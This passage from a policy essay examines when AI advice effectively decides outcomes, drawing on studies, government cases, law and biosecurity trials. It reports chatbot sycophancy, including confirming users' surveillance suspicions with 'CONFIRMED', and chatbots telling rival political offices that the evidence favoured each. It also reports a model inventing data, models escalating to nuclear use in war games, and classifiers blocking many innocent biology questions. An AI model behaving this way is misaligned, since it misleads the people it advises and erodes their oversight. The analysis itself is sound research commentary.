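The second condition requires a minister to reject bad advice more often than good advice, which she can't do by ignoring the AI altogether. If she threw away every list of bids unread, she would avoid the bad recommendations but get no benefit from the good ones. The average rate at which people follow advice can hide whether they meet this condition, because an official who trusts the AI too much and another who trusts it too little may together follow about the right share of advice.

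### When an AI only makes a prediction

An AI can also change what people do without recommending anything. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapted Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory, for experiments with 1,305 people. Participants could take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A always contained $1, and Box B contained either $3 or nothing. The researchers told participants that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B contained $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take only Box B. Their choice could not change what was in Box B, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more.

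In the first study, 41 of 100 participants gave up the certain dollar when they thought an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had decided what went in Box B. In a second study with 601 people, 42 to 45 per cent gave up the dollar with the AI and 15 per cent with a random generator. No AI had actually made any predictions. Across the two studies, believing that an AI had made the prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by about 3.4.

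Some philosophers would defend taking only Box B. If the AI usually predicts people correctly, then a person who takes one box has evidence that Box B is full. Suppose it is right with probability p whatever she chooses. On this reasoning, her expected winnings in dollars are

- 3p if she takes only Box B
- 1 + 3(1 − p) if she takes both

The first is larger only if p is greater than two thirds. In the second study, participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average, and those who took one box gave similar estimates to those who took both. Some participants may have thought the AI was more accurate than that, but the average estimate was too low to justify giving up the dollar, even on this reasoning.

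The effect also occurs with human experts. In a third study, Naito and Shirado described everyday situations to participants, such as choosing whether to accept a job interview when another employer has already made its decision based on a prediction of whether you would accept. Participants gave up the extra option in 11 per cent of cases when there was no prediction, 27 per cent when an AI made the prediction, and 37 per cent when a human expert did.

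Experience weakened the effect but did not remove it. In a fourth study, people made the original choice five times and saw the result after each round. When the supposed AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, Box B was always empty, and fewer people chose it alone as the rounds went on. In the last round, 31 per cent still chose only Box B, about twice the share who did so with the random generator in the second study. The comparison is imperfect because people in the second study chose only once and could not learn from earlier results.

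The stakes were only a few dollars, and the puzzle is deliberately strange, but it shows a gap in the second condition. That condition depends on people receiving advice they can check and reject, and these participants never saw the prediction before choosing.

### Whether reliance grows with use

Laboratory studies usually last an hour or two, too short to show the slow growth in Oberman's model. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model to classify 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for cases in which Claude might give a user false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

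Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send the chatbot's words unchanged. A few came back to say they regretted it.

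These figures measure the potential for harm. Someone who sends a message that a chatbot wrote may agree with every word, and so may not have given up control. The researchers found signs that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of regret or similar harm after users handed over an action to the chatbot in 0.018 per cent. Both figures are probably too low, because users who were misled may never realise it or may not return to tell the chatbot.

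In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. Users may have come to trust the chatbot more, or different people may have been giving ratings. The data also do not follow the same users from month to month, so the overall rate could have risen because many new users arrived who already wanted a chatbot to make their decisions, even if nobody's reliance had grown.

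The evidence for growth within a conversation is better. Conversations that risked giving users false beliefs usually got worse as they went on. A user would describe a suspicion, the chatbot would confirm it, and the user would return with a larger one. Conversations in which users asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages more often stayed stable throughout.

#### Answers that please the user

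The chatbot most often risked giving users false beliefs through sycophancy, which means shaping answers to please the user at the expense of accuracy. It made things up outright less often. In some conversations, it treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that a user was under surveillance, and wrote "CONFIRMED".

Training chatbots on user ratings may encourage replies that could disempower users. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to conversations in general. Developers who train chatbots on ratings often use a preference model, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and found that it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower the user.

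These findings are consistent with the assumption in Oberman's model that people who rely on an adviser give it higher ratings. They don't establish that reliance causes the higher ratings, because a user who already likes an answer may be more likely both to follow it and to click the thumbs-up.

Tests of wrong advice also miss the harm from sycophancy. Chanda and colleagues measured resistance among doctors who were right when CORA was wrong. A sycophantic adviser would do harm by agreeing with a doctor who was already wrong. She would have no reason to reject its answer, and a study that counted only changes of mind would record no harm.

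### Can a person reject bad advice?

People often can, so the second condition is not empty, but they do it much less reliably than the word "advisory" suggests. The skin-disease study allows a rough estimate of the catch rate, the share of bad recommendations that reviewers stop. The doctors were right 71 per cent of the time on their own, and those who were right kept their answer 65 per cent of the time when CORA was wrong. If those rates held independently, a doctor would end up with the right answer in about

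0.71 × 0.65 = 46 per cent

of cases in which the advice was wrong. This is close to the 40 per cent assumed for hurried reviewers in the earlier calculation, and far from the 90 per cent assumed for attentive ones. The true figure may be lower, since questions that defeat an AI are probably harder for doctors too. It could also differ a great deal in other work.

These doctors had advantages that many decision-makers lack. They were answering questions in their own field, had written down an answer before seeing the AI's, and knew a study was under way. The finance minister with two hundred bids, by contrast, has not drawn up an allocation of her own.

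The minister would also meet errors less often than one group of doctors in the Pakistan study, who missed some even though the researchers had planted errors in half of their cases. If only one of the two hundred recommendations she receives is wrong, she has much less reason to check each one, just as Aghion and Tirole's superior checks less when her subordinate is better informed. But fewer errors also do less harm, so catching only a small share of them may be tolerable for small grants that the ministry can take back.

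More time might not stop people from following wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often experts gave up a correct judgement, though it seemed to make their estimates worse when they did. The traffic-light warning improved doctors' scores, and experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, so a ministry could reasonably invest in both warnings and expertise. It would also have to measure how often its officials catch the model's errors. For example, it could add known errors to the model's lists before officials review them, then remove any they miss before the minister signs.

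## What happens when governments and firms take AI advice?

A ministry can't measure how often its officials catch an AI's errors unless it knows when they are using one. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) describes a German case that shows how hard this can be to know. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He asks for an outline and two or three more ideas, thinks about the reply, and asks again, usually four or five times. AlgorithmWatch, the research and advocacy group where Marsh works, filed a freedom of information request for the prompts he had written as minister. His ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in that role. Both statements can be true only if structuring his thoughts doesn't count as ministerial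 work, which Marsh finds hard to accept.

British ministers have drawn a similar line. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that neither the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, nor the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025, though both used AI privately. A government spokesperson said that ministers steered the work and made the final decisions. But ministers may still be taking AI advice indirectly, because they read what officials write and many officials use AI. HeadTopics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy* reports that 27 per cent of respondents to the 2025 Civil Service People Survey said AI saved them at least an hour a week, as did 50 per cent of those at the Treasury.

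Outsiders rarely find out what officials ask AI systems. New Scientist obtained seven prompts written by Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, including one that asked which podcasts he should appear on and another that asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. Marsh reports that the government rejected later requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious".

Chatbots also change who controls what information reaches a minister. Officials traditionally decide what she reads and in what order. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* points out that a minister who can ask a chatbot instead may get better at challenging officials, or may become attached to shallow talking points. The paper also warns that a chatbot's draft can favour one political principle over another without anyone noticing, so the minister never sees the trade-off. An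 expert official might spot this, but junior officials become experts largely by gathering evidence and turning it into proposals, which is the work that chatbots do fastest. Over a decade, a ministry could lose its ability to catch errors even if none of its present staff became less careful.

### Answers that change with the reader

Marsh and his co-author Michele Loi tested how details that an official might put in a prompt affect chatbots' answers. In one test, a fictional policy analyst had to answer two emails before a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation. One came from the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model's answer to Esken's office was that the evidence favoured strong regulation, while its answer to Merz's office was that the evidence favoured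 caution about sweeping regulation. The stated confidence was medium in both answers.

The politician's name may not have been the only cause of the reversal. Esken's email said her office supported strong rules and feared market concentration, while Merz's said his office feared the cost of compliance. The prompt also told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. A human aide might have given each office different arguments for the same reasons, but a good one would not have told both that the evidence was on their side, especially as both emails asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainty.

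A second test changed only the source of an argument. The model rated the same pro-nuclear passage 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economic institute at the university ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The explanation it generated was that the foundation was very unlikely to have said this. That doubt was reasonable, since the researchers had attached the same words to both organisations, but doubt about who wrote an argument is no reason to think the argument is weaker. If the foundation had endorsed nuclear power, its support would have been unusually strong evidence, because it would have been arguing against its own position.

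The tests were small, and Marsh does not claim they show how often such reversals happen. Some similar changes made no difference, and in some cases the chatbot pointed out that the user wanted support for a particular view. But the tests do show an error that ordinary fact-checking would miss, because an official could find it only by asking the question again for a different reader.

AlgorithmWatch's guidelines for officials, Helming and Marsh's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, recommend this "swap test". They also recommend making one named person responsible for each use of a chatbot that could influence a decision. That person would keep a short record of what the chatbot contributed and what they accepted or challenged, and a colleague would check it. If several officials have used chatbots and reached the same view, the guidelines say managers should treat this as shared influence,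 not as independent agreement. The record would make a signature more informative, because a reviewer who had considered no alternative would have nothing to write down. Keeping it would also take some of the time the chatbot was supposed to save.

Without such records, a match between a policy and chatbots' answers does not show that the policy came from a chatbot. In April 2025 the United States announced tariffs that fell heavily on some very poor countries. Observers worked out a formula that reproduced the figures. Several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits, along with warnings that it was simplistic and risky. Marsh thinks a chatbot may have supplied the formula but calls the claim "unprovable". An official could easily have thought of such a simple formula without one.

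### AI in a national budget

The British government used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in its June 2025 Spending Review, according to *The silent coup*, a New Statesman article (Dunn, 2026). Dunn concludes that foreign software "helps decide how much our government spends" on housing, schools, hospitals and border control.

That conclusion goes further than his evidence. Dunn interviewed dozens of officials, advisers, technologists and politicians, but most asked not to be named. He identifies no source for this claim and gives no example of an allocation that changed because of the analysis. "Analyse" could mean summarising the bids, which would leave the Treasury to compare them itself, or ranking them, which would give the software much more influence.

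*Let’s play cost-cutting* (Grice, 2025), an article in the Independent, describes a separate Treasury tool that ministers also used before the review. Working in small groups, they could raise or cut each department's budget and see the effects. If their spending broke the government's fiscal rules, the screen flashed red and showed how far income tax would have to rise. Darren Jones, the Treasury minister in charge of the review, called the tool "HMT GPT", after His Majesty's Treasury.

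As Grice describes it, the tool left the choices to ministers but drew their attention to one consequence. The Treasury could have built a version that flashed red when the wait for a criminal trial passed two years, and ministers would then have faced the same choices with a different danger in mind. The Treasury was also negotiating for savings, and some ministers complained privately that Jones did not understand what the cuts would do. Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, the Treasury could influence the decision by choosing what to measure, even if every number was right.

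### AI ministers and cabinet advisers

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced Diella, a virtual minister for public procurement that had started as an assistant on a government website. He said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. But he has also said that his government was delegating only the rapid processing of data to Diella, not final decisions, as El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports.

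Diella received its title well before its powers. A year later, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, still described AI in procurement as an aim for the following autumn, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. In November 2026, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new procurement system. Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë* says people will continue to make the decisions. Diella would gather information about each business from more than 40 public registers and oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of maximum budgets, and the examination and evaluation of bids.

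These tasks can settle who wins before anyone makes a decision. Suppose a town needs a rubbish lorry, and the specification calls for a loading height that only one manufacturer offers. That manufacturer submits the only valid bid, so whoever wrote the specification has in effect chosen the winner, even though another official has formal authority over the purchase. If Albania builds the system as Rama describes it, the most important safeguard will be having a person check the specifications early enough to change them.

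On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a "Cabinet AI Advisor" made up of 32 specialised AI advisers, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM. The system assesses the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal, compares it with practice in other countries, and makes recommendations. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved another system, supported by the AI Advisor, for issuing Cabinet decisions "within a governed framework". The AI is still an adviser if a minister has to approve each decision before it is issued, but the announcement does not state whether this is required.

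UAE ministers also have reasons not to resist. In April the government announced a plan to move half of its sectors and services to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". WAM's *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026) says the government will assess ministers on how well and how quickly they adopt the change. In November the Cabinet approved a strategy that aims to at least halve the time needed to carry out operations and develop strategies, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). A minister who stops to question a recommendation could therefore hurt her assessment. She has a formal right to refuse it, but the second condition requires more than that.

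The Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews proposed policies and laws before they reach the Cabinet and makes recommendations on them (WAM, *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*, 2026). But the new AI system serves both the council and the Cabinet, so the council may not catch the system's mistakes.

### Judges and risk scores

American judges had algorithmic advice long before chatbots, and they often ignored it. Many courts give judges a risk score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. In 2011 Kentucky made judges consider such a score before deciding whether to release a defendant awaiting trial. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar and economist Megan Stevenson found that the law changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly, and that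 the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime by released defendants also rose.

Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found a different pattern in Virginia, where judges saw risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. The scores led to longer sentences for high-scoring defendants and shorter ones for low-scoring defendants, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, although young people are more likely to reoffend. This leniency was not necessarily a mistake, because courts have long given young people lighter sentences on the grounds that they seem less to blame, and the scores measured only risk.

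The freedom to override advice can also introduce unfairness. Economist Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate risk scores.

Frequent departures from a score's recommendations are not evidence of good judgement. Suppose a score leads to the right choice between release and detention in 80 of 100 cases, and a judge departs from it in 30 cases chosen at random. She will reverse about 24 correct recommendations and 6 incorrect ones, so she will be right in only about 62 cases. Her departures improve accuracy only if more than half of them correct an error. This is hard to measure in real courts, because nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have returned for trial.

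The American studies show that automation bias is not inevitable, but they may be a poor guide to how judges would treat a chatbot. A risk score is a single number with no argument attached, so a judge can disagree with it without having to answer a page of plausible reasons. Judges also have long experience of making these decisions without a score, and the law protects their right to do so. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed the use of a risk score in sentencing, but said that the score could not determine the sentence and required a written warning about its limitations.

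### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers use simulations because they can't experiment with advice in a real nuclear crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of eight fictional countries. All five models sometimes escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the 21 games, and no model surrendered.

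These results are a good reason not to let a language model command an army. They are much weaker evidence about models as advisers, because the models in these games made the decisions themselves, with no president who could reject a recommendation to launch. To test the effect of advice, researchers would have to randomly assign officers recommendations that vary in aggressiveness and measure how much these affect their decisions.

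The simulations could also exaggerate how aggressive a model would be in practice. A model trained on thousands of thrillers and war games may continue a crisis the way those stories usually do. It may also escalate more readily if it can detect that the situation is fictional and nobody will die. If a designer offers ten kinds of attack and two kinds of compromise, even random choices will look warlike. War games with human players have some of the same problems, since the players also know that the game is not real.

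Comparing models with people helps separate the effects of the game from those of the model. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed significantly over particular actions. The choices also varied between models, and with whether a model decided for a team directly or first wrote out a discussion between the players. An army that tested one arrangement and then used another could therefore get quite different advice from what it saw in testing.

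Simulations might also make a model look safer than it is. A real commander may have only minutes to decide and little time to question a recommendation. If both sides rely on similar models, each could receive a warning that the other is about to attack and then see the other's preparations as confirmation.

### Advisers that already move markets

Some companies already have great influence over business decisions without any formal authority. A proxy adviser, for example, recommends how investment funds should vote at companies' annual meetings, though it owns no shares and casts no votes itself. A fund with shares in several thousand companies has little to gain from studying every executive's pay, so it has good reason to buy recommendations.

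In *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016), Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen measured how much proxy advisers influence shareholder votes on pay plans. Shareholders might oppose a bad plan even without a negative recommendation, so Malenko and Shen used a rule at Institutional Shareholder Services, the largest proxy adviser, which examined pay more closely if a company's returns fell below a cut-off. Companies just below the cut-off received more negative recommendations than those just above it, but were otherwise very similar. A negative recommendation reduced shareholders' support for a pay plan by about 25 percentage points.

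A credit rating can have even more direct effects. Rating agencies describe their ratings as opinions about whether a borrower will repay, but many funds have rules that restrict them to bonds above a certain rating. If a small downgrade takes a bond below that limit, those funds may have to sell it, even if their managers disagree with the agency.

When many investors rely on the same few opinions, they can all be wrong together. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that the credit rating agency Moody's had given its highest rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's rated these securities but did not buy them for investors. It later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, and investors lost money on them.

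AI is now taking over some of this work. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset management business would stop using outside proxy advisers for votes at American companies. Its own AI system, Proxy IQ, would instead analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers, whose role would stay the same.

This could make voting more varied. If each large investor built its own system and gave it different instructions, one faulty recommendation would affect only that investor's votes. The benefit would be smaller if most of the systems used the same two or three language models. Shared errors would also be harder to notice, because companies could read a proxy adviser's published policies and complain about them, but may never see the instructions inside an investor's private system.

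### When the law treats advice as a decision

European data protection law has had to address when a recommendation counts as a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company that only calculates scores could argue that only its clients make decisions.

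SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made this argument in a case that reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied a negative assessment. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

In December 2023 the Court ruled in case C-634/21 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court was worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not do so because it didn't know how the score was calculated. The German court that referred the case had observed that a low score led to refusal in almost all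 cases. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the ruling treats whoever has real authority, rather than formal authority, as the decision-maker.

The ruling makes it harder for a firm to escape the law by calling a decision advice, but firms still have a reason to try. Suppose a bank automatically refuses 1,000 applicants with low scores each month. It could instead show each score to a clerk who clicks "refuse". If she refuses 990 of them, a court would have good grounds to say that the bank draws strongly on the score. The bank could respond by telling her to accept one applicant in ten, regardless of what is in the file. Its records would then show a person who often overrides the score, although she had reviewed nothing. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by saying that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture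 is not enough.

The EU's AI Act creates a similar incentive for the companies that develop AI. It imposes extra duties on uses it lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, hiring and helping judges to interpret the law. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment that a person will make. The developer makes this judgement first, so a company selling a research assistant to courts would save money by describing it as preparatory. But the preparation may matter most, because if the assistant finds nine precedents for one side and misses the three for the other, the judge will base her own decision on one-sided research. The Act partly closes this gap by denying the exemption to any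 listed system that profiles individuals, which would cover most credit scores.

Article 14 requires systems that count as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. This is close to the second condition, but Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Doctors whose hospital gives them an override button and a warning about automation bias could still miss half of the errors. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has delayed the high-risk rules, and those for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027.

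The same problem arises in employment law. California's law of September 2026 concerns firing by AI alone. If a manager signs off on a firing, AI did not act alone in the most literal sense, so the protection such a law gives depends on what the manager has to do before signing. A manager who checks the shift records and hears the employee's side, which might take a day, is far more likely to discover that the software confused two people with the same name than one who spends a minute reading an AI's summary of the employee's failures.

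These laws barely apply to the finance ministry. Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them, which does not cover allocations between departments. The AI Act's list does not include advising a cabinet on spending or running public procurement. The Act also does not yet bind Albania, as MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes. A bank that uses AI to refuse one person a loan may therefore have stricter legal duties than a government that uses it to divide a national budget.

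### Who checks the person taking the advice?

The third condition, that the person's own power is checked, depends mostly on institutions that existed before AI. Two weeks after Britain published its Spending Review, MPs on the Treasury Committee questioned Jones and the Treasury's director general for public spending (*Oral evidence*, 2025). Such a committee can ask why one department did better than another, whether a person or an AI analysed the bids. It is less able to find a fault in an analysis it doesn't know about. Dunn reports that text written by a language model has already become part of an act of parliament, and that the officials involved decided not to make this public. Members of parliament could still reject the text, but they had no particular reason to look for the mistakes language models tend to make.

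Albania shows why the people who control an AI need checking as well as the AI. Diella's speech to parliament included the claim that the AI, unlike humans, had no relatives to favour and no friends to give contracts to. That is true of the software, but people choose its data and write its instructions. El País reports that Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors placed the director of the state's digital agency and her deputy, who had designed Diella, under house arrest in a case that includes allegations of rigged tenders. The prosecutors also accused the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, of violating equality in public tenders, and in February 2026 the Constitutional Court barred her from carrying out her duties.

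These are accusations, and El País does not report that anyone used Diella to rig a contract. But the prosecutors and the court were able to act against powerful people because they did not answer to those people. The prosecutors' and court's power had limits. Rama criticised the court's ruling and opposed lifting Balluku's parliamentary immunity. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, warned that without integrity in the surrounding system, AI could become a black box that centralises power instead of exposing abuse.

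The UAE Cabinet, which has an AI adviser, faces fewer outside checks. The country's Federal National Council is mainly consultative, so no elected legislature can reject the Cabinet's decisions. A better adviser may help the Cabinet govern well, but it will also help it carry out a bad policy more efficiently. The 32 AI advisers can only recommend against such a policy to the ministers who proposed it.

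## Can advice help someone who intends harm?

A government needs officials to carry out a bad policy, and some of them may object, but a private person planning an attack can ask a chatbot for help without telling anyone. Leaving the decision to that person is no safeguard, because he wants the harm that the advice makes possible. His catch rate in the earlier calculation is zero, however expert and attentive he is.

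Some of the things that make an advisory system safer for other users make it more useful to someone who intends harm. More accurate answers help him. If he can recognise bad advice, he will also discard the system's mistakes and end up with a better plan than a gullible attacker would. Only one of the four conditions, that the person's own power is checked, deals with him directly, and it often fails because the people who could stop him don't know what he is doing.

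Much of the research on this problem concerns biological weapons, which could in principle let a small group kill very many people. Researchers try to measure "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with an AI than with other sources such as a search engine.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. The trial used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The chatbots ran without safety classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous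 requests. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use language models, but none in laboratory technique.

The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing human cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

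Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at about 86 per cent.

This estimate can be positive even though the main result was null, because only nine people completed the core sequence. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8 per cent and AI would have appeared to help. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent to finish without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The combined model draws on many more successes, so it can detect a smaller effect. But the researchers added this model after low completion rates had weakened the planned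 analysis, and its interval still includes no effect and even a reduction in success. The trial suggests that mid-2025 chatbots did not make novices competent in eight weeks but may have helped them a little.

The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because manual technique is easier to learn by watching. In one task requiring genetic analysis, the chatbots often gave wrong answers, which a novice might not have noticed. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

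A real attempt would be harder in some ways. In the study, the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, nobody had to work in secret, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, partly because newer models make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them.

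### Tests with 2026 models

Trials with people take so long that the models they test are often out of date when the results appear. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial of a language model in medicine tested one released 21 months earlier. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by November 2026.

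Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a written test in which 20 people with no scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used the company's model, Beam, and ten used a rival, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help, and it says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

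The result is mildly reassuring, but the test could not measure uplift because no participants worked without AI. The gap between the averages, 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, also depends heavily on one Kimi user who scored 56. That person may simply have been unusually able. But if many people attempt an attack, the danger comes from the few who get furthest, so an average or median can hide the result that matters most.

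AI seems to help more with work that people do entirely on a computer. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate on such tasks than novices with only the internet. It also cites two earlier studies, by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, that found no significant benefit. The contrast between 4.16 and 1.4 fits the idea that a chatbot can supply knowledge more easily than manual skill, but the comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different tasks and measures of success.

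### Anthropic's weapons thresholds

Developers must also judge whether a model could help people who already have training. Anthropic uses two thresholds for this. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one.

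Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, treats the model as having reached CB-1, although the company says it is hard to be fully confident either way. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 again put the model above CB-1 and, "with some uncertainty", below CB-2.

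Anthropic's strongest piece of evidence for CB-2 in June came from an exercise with a beneficial purpose, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists each worked with an expert in language models for 16 hours. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days to produce without AI, though no team worked without AI for comparison. With only three teams of each kind, the ranking could be luck.

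The evidence against CB-2 was that Mythos 5 rarely produced new ideas and often showed poor judgement. It invented data, made overoptimistic plans, and sometimes carried out a request even after identifying a flaw in it. In another exercise, five teams used it to develop catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps.

Anthropic found in its chemical tests that the model was more useful to people with more expertise. Expertise helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, and it would also help an attacker correct the model's errors. So even if Hong and colleagues' result is right about novices, it is a poor guide to what AI could do for a trained group.

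A model that falls short of CB-2 can still add risk. CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace a specialist, but a group that already has a specialist could benefit from working faster. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could probably speed up such a group and materially raise its chances of success. The company describes the resulting risk of catastrophe as low, but higher than for any of its earlier models.

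Anthropic made these assessments of its own products. It employed outside experts for some tests, but it chose the thresholds and made the final judgements. Because it earns money from the models, it has some incentive to play down the danger, and perhaps some to advertise how capable they are. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, urges the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger tests with people and conduct independent risk assessments.

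### Limits on content and users

Restricting these systems to an advisory role would not have changed any of these results. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people did all the laboratory work and the chatbots only advised them. Keeping AI systems from acting may prevent incidents in which agents exceed their permissions, but it can't stop a person from carrying out harmful advice. To do that, a developer has to limit what the system tells people or who can use it.

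Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. Fable 5 is for general use, and its classifiers check for requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, among other subjects. If a request triggers a classifier in Anthropic's app, an older model answers instead and the app notifies the user. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and only users Anthropic has vetted can access it. A biologist could use either model purely as an adviser, but they would not give her the same answers.

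A limit on content has to work from the request, and a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. Suppose people ask a million questions about biology, 100 of them in preparation for an attack. A classifier that blocks 95 per cent of the dangerous questions and 2 per cent of the innocent ones would stop 95 dangerous questions and about 20,000 innocent ones. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biological questions got him moved to the older model.

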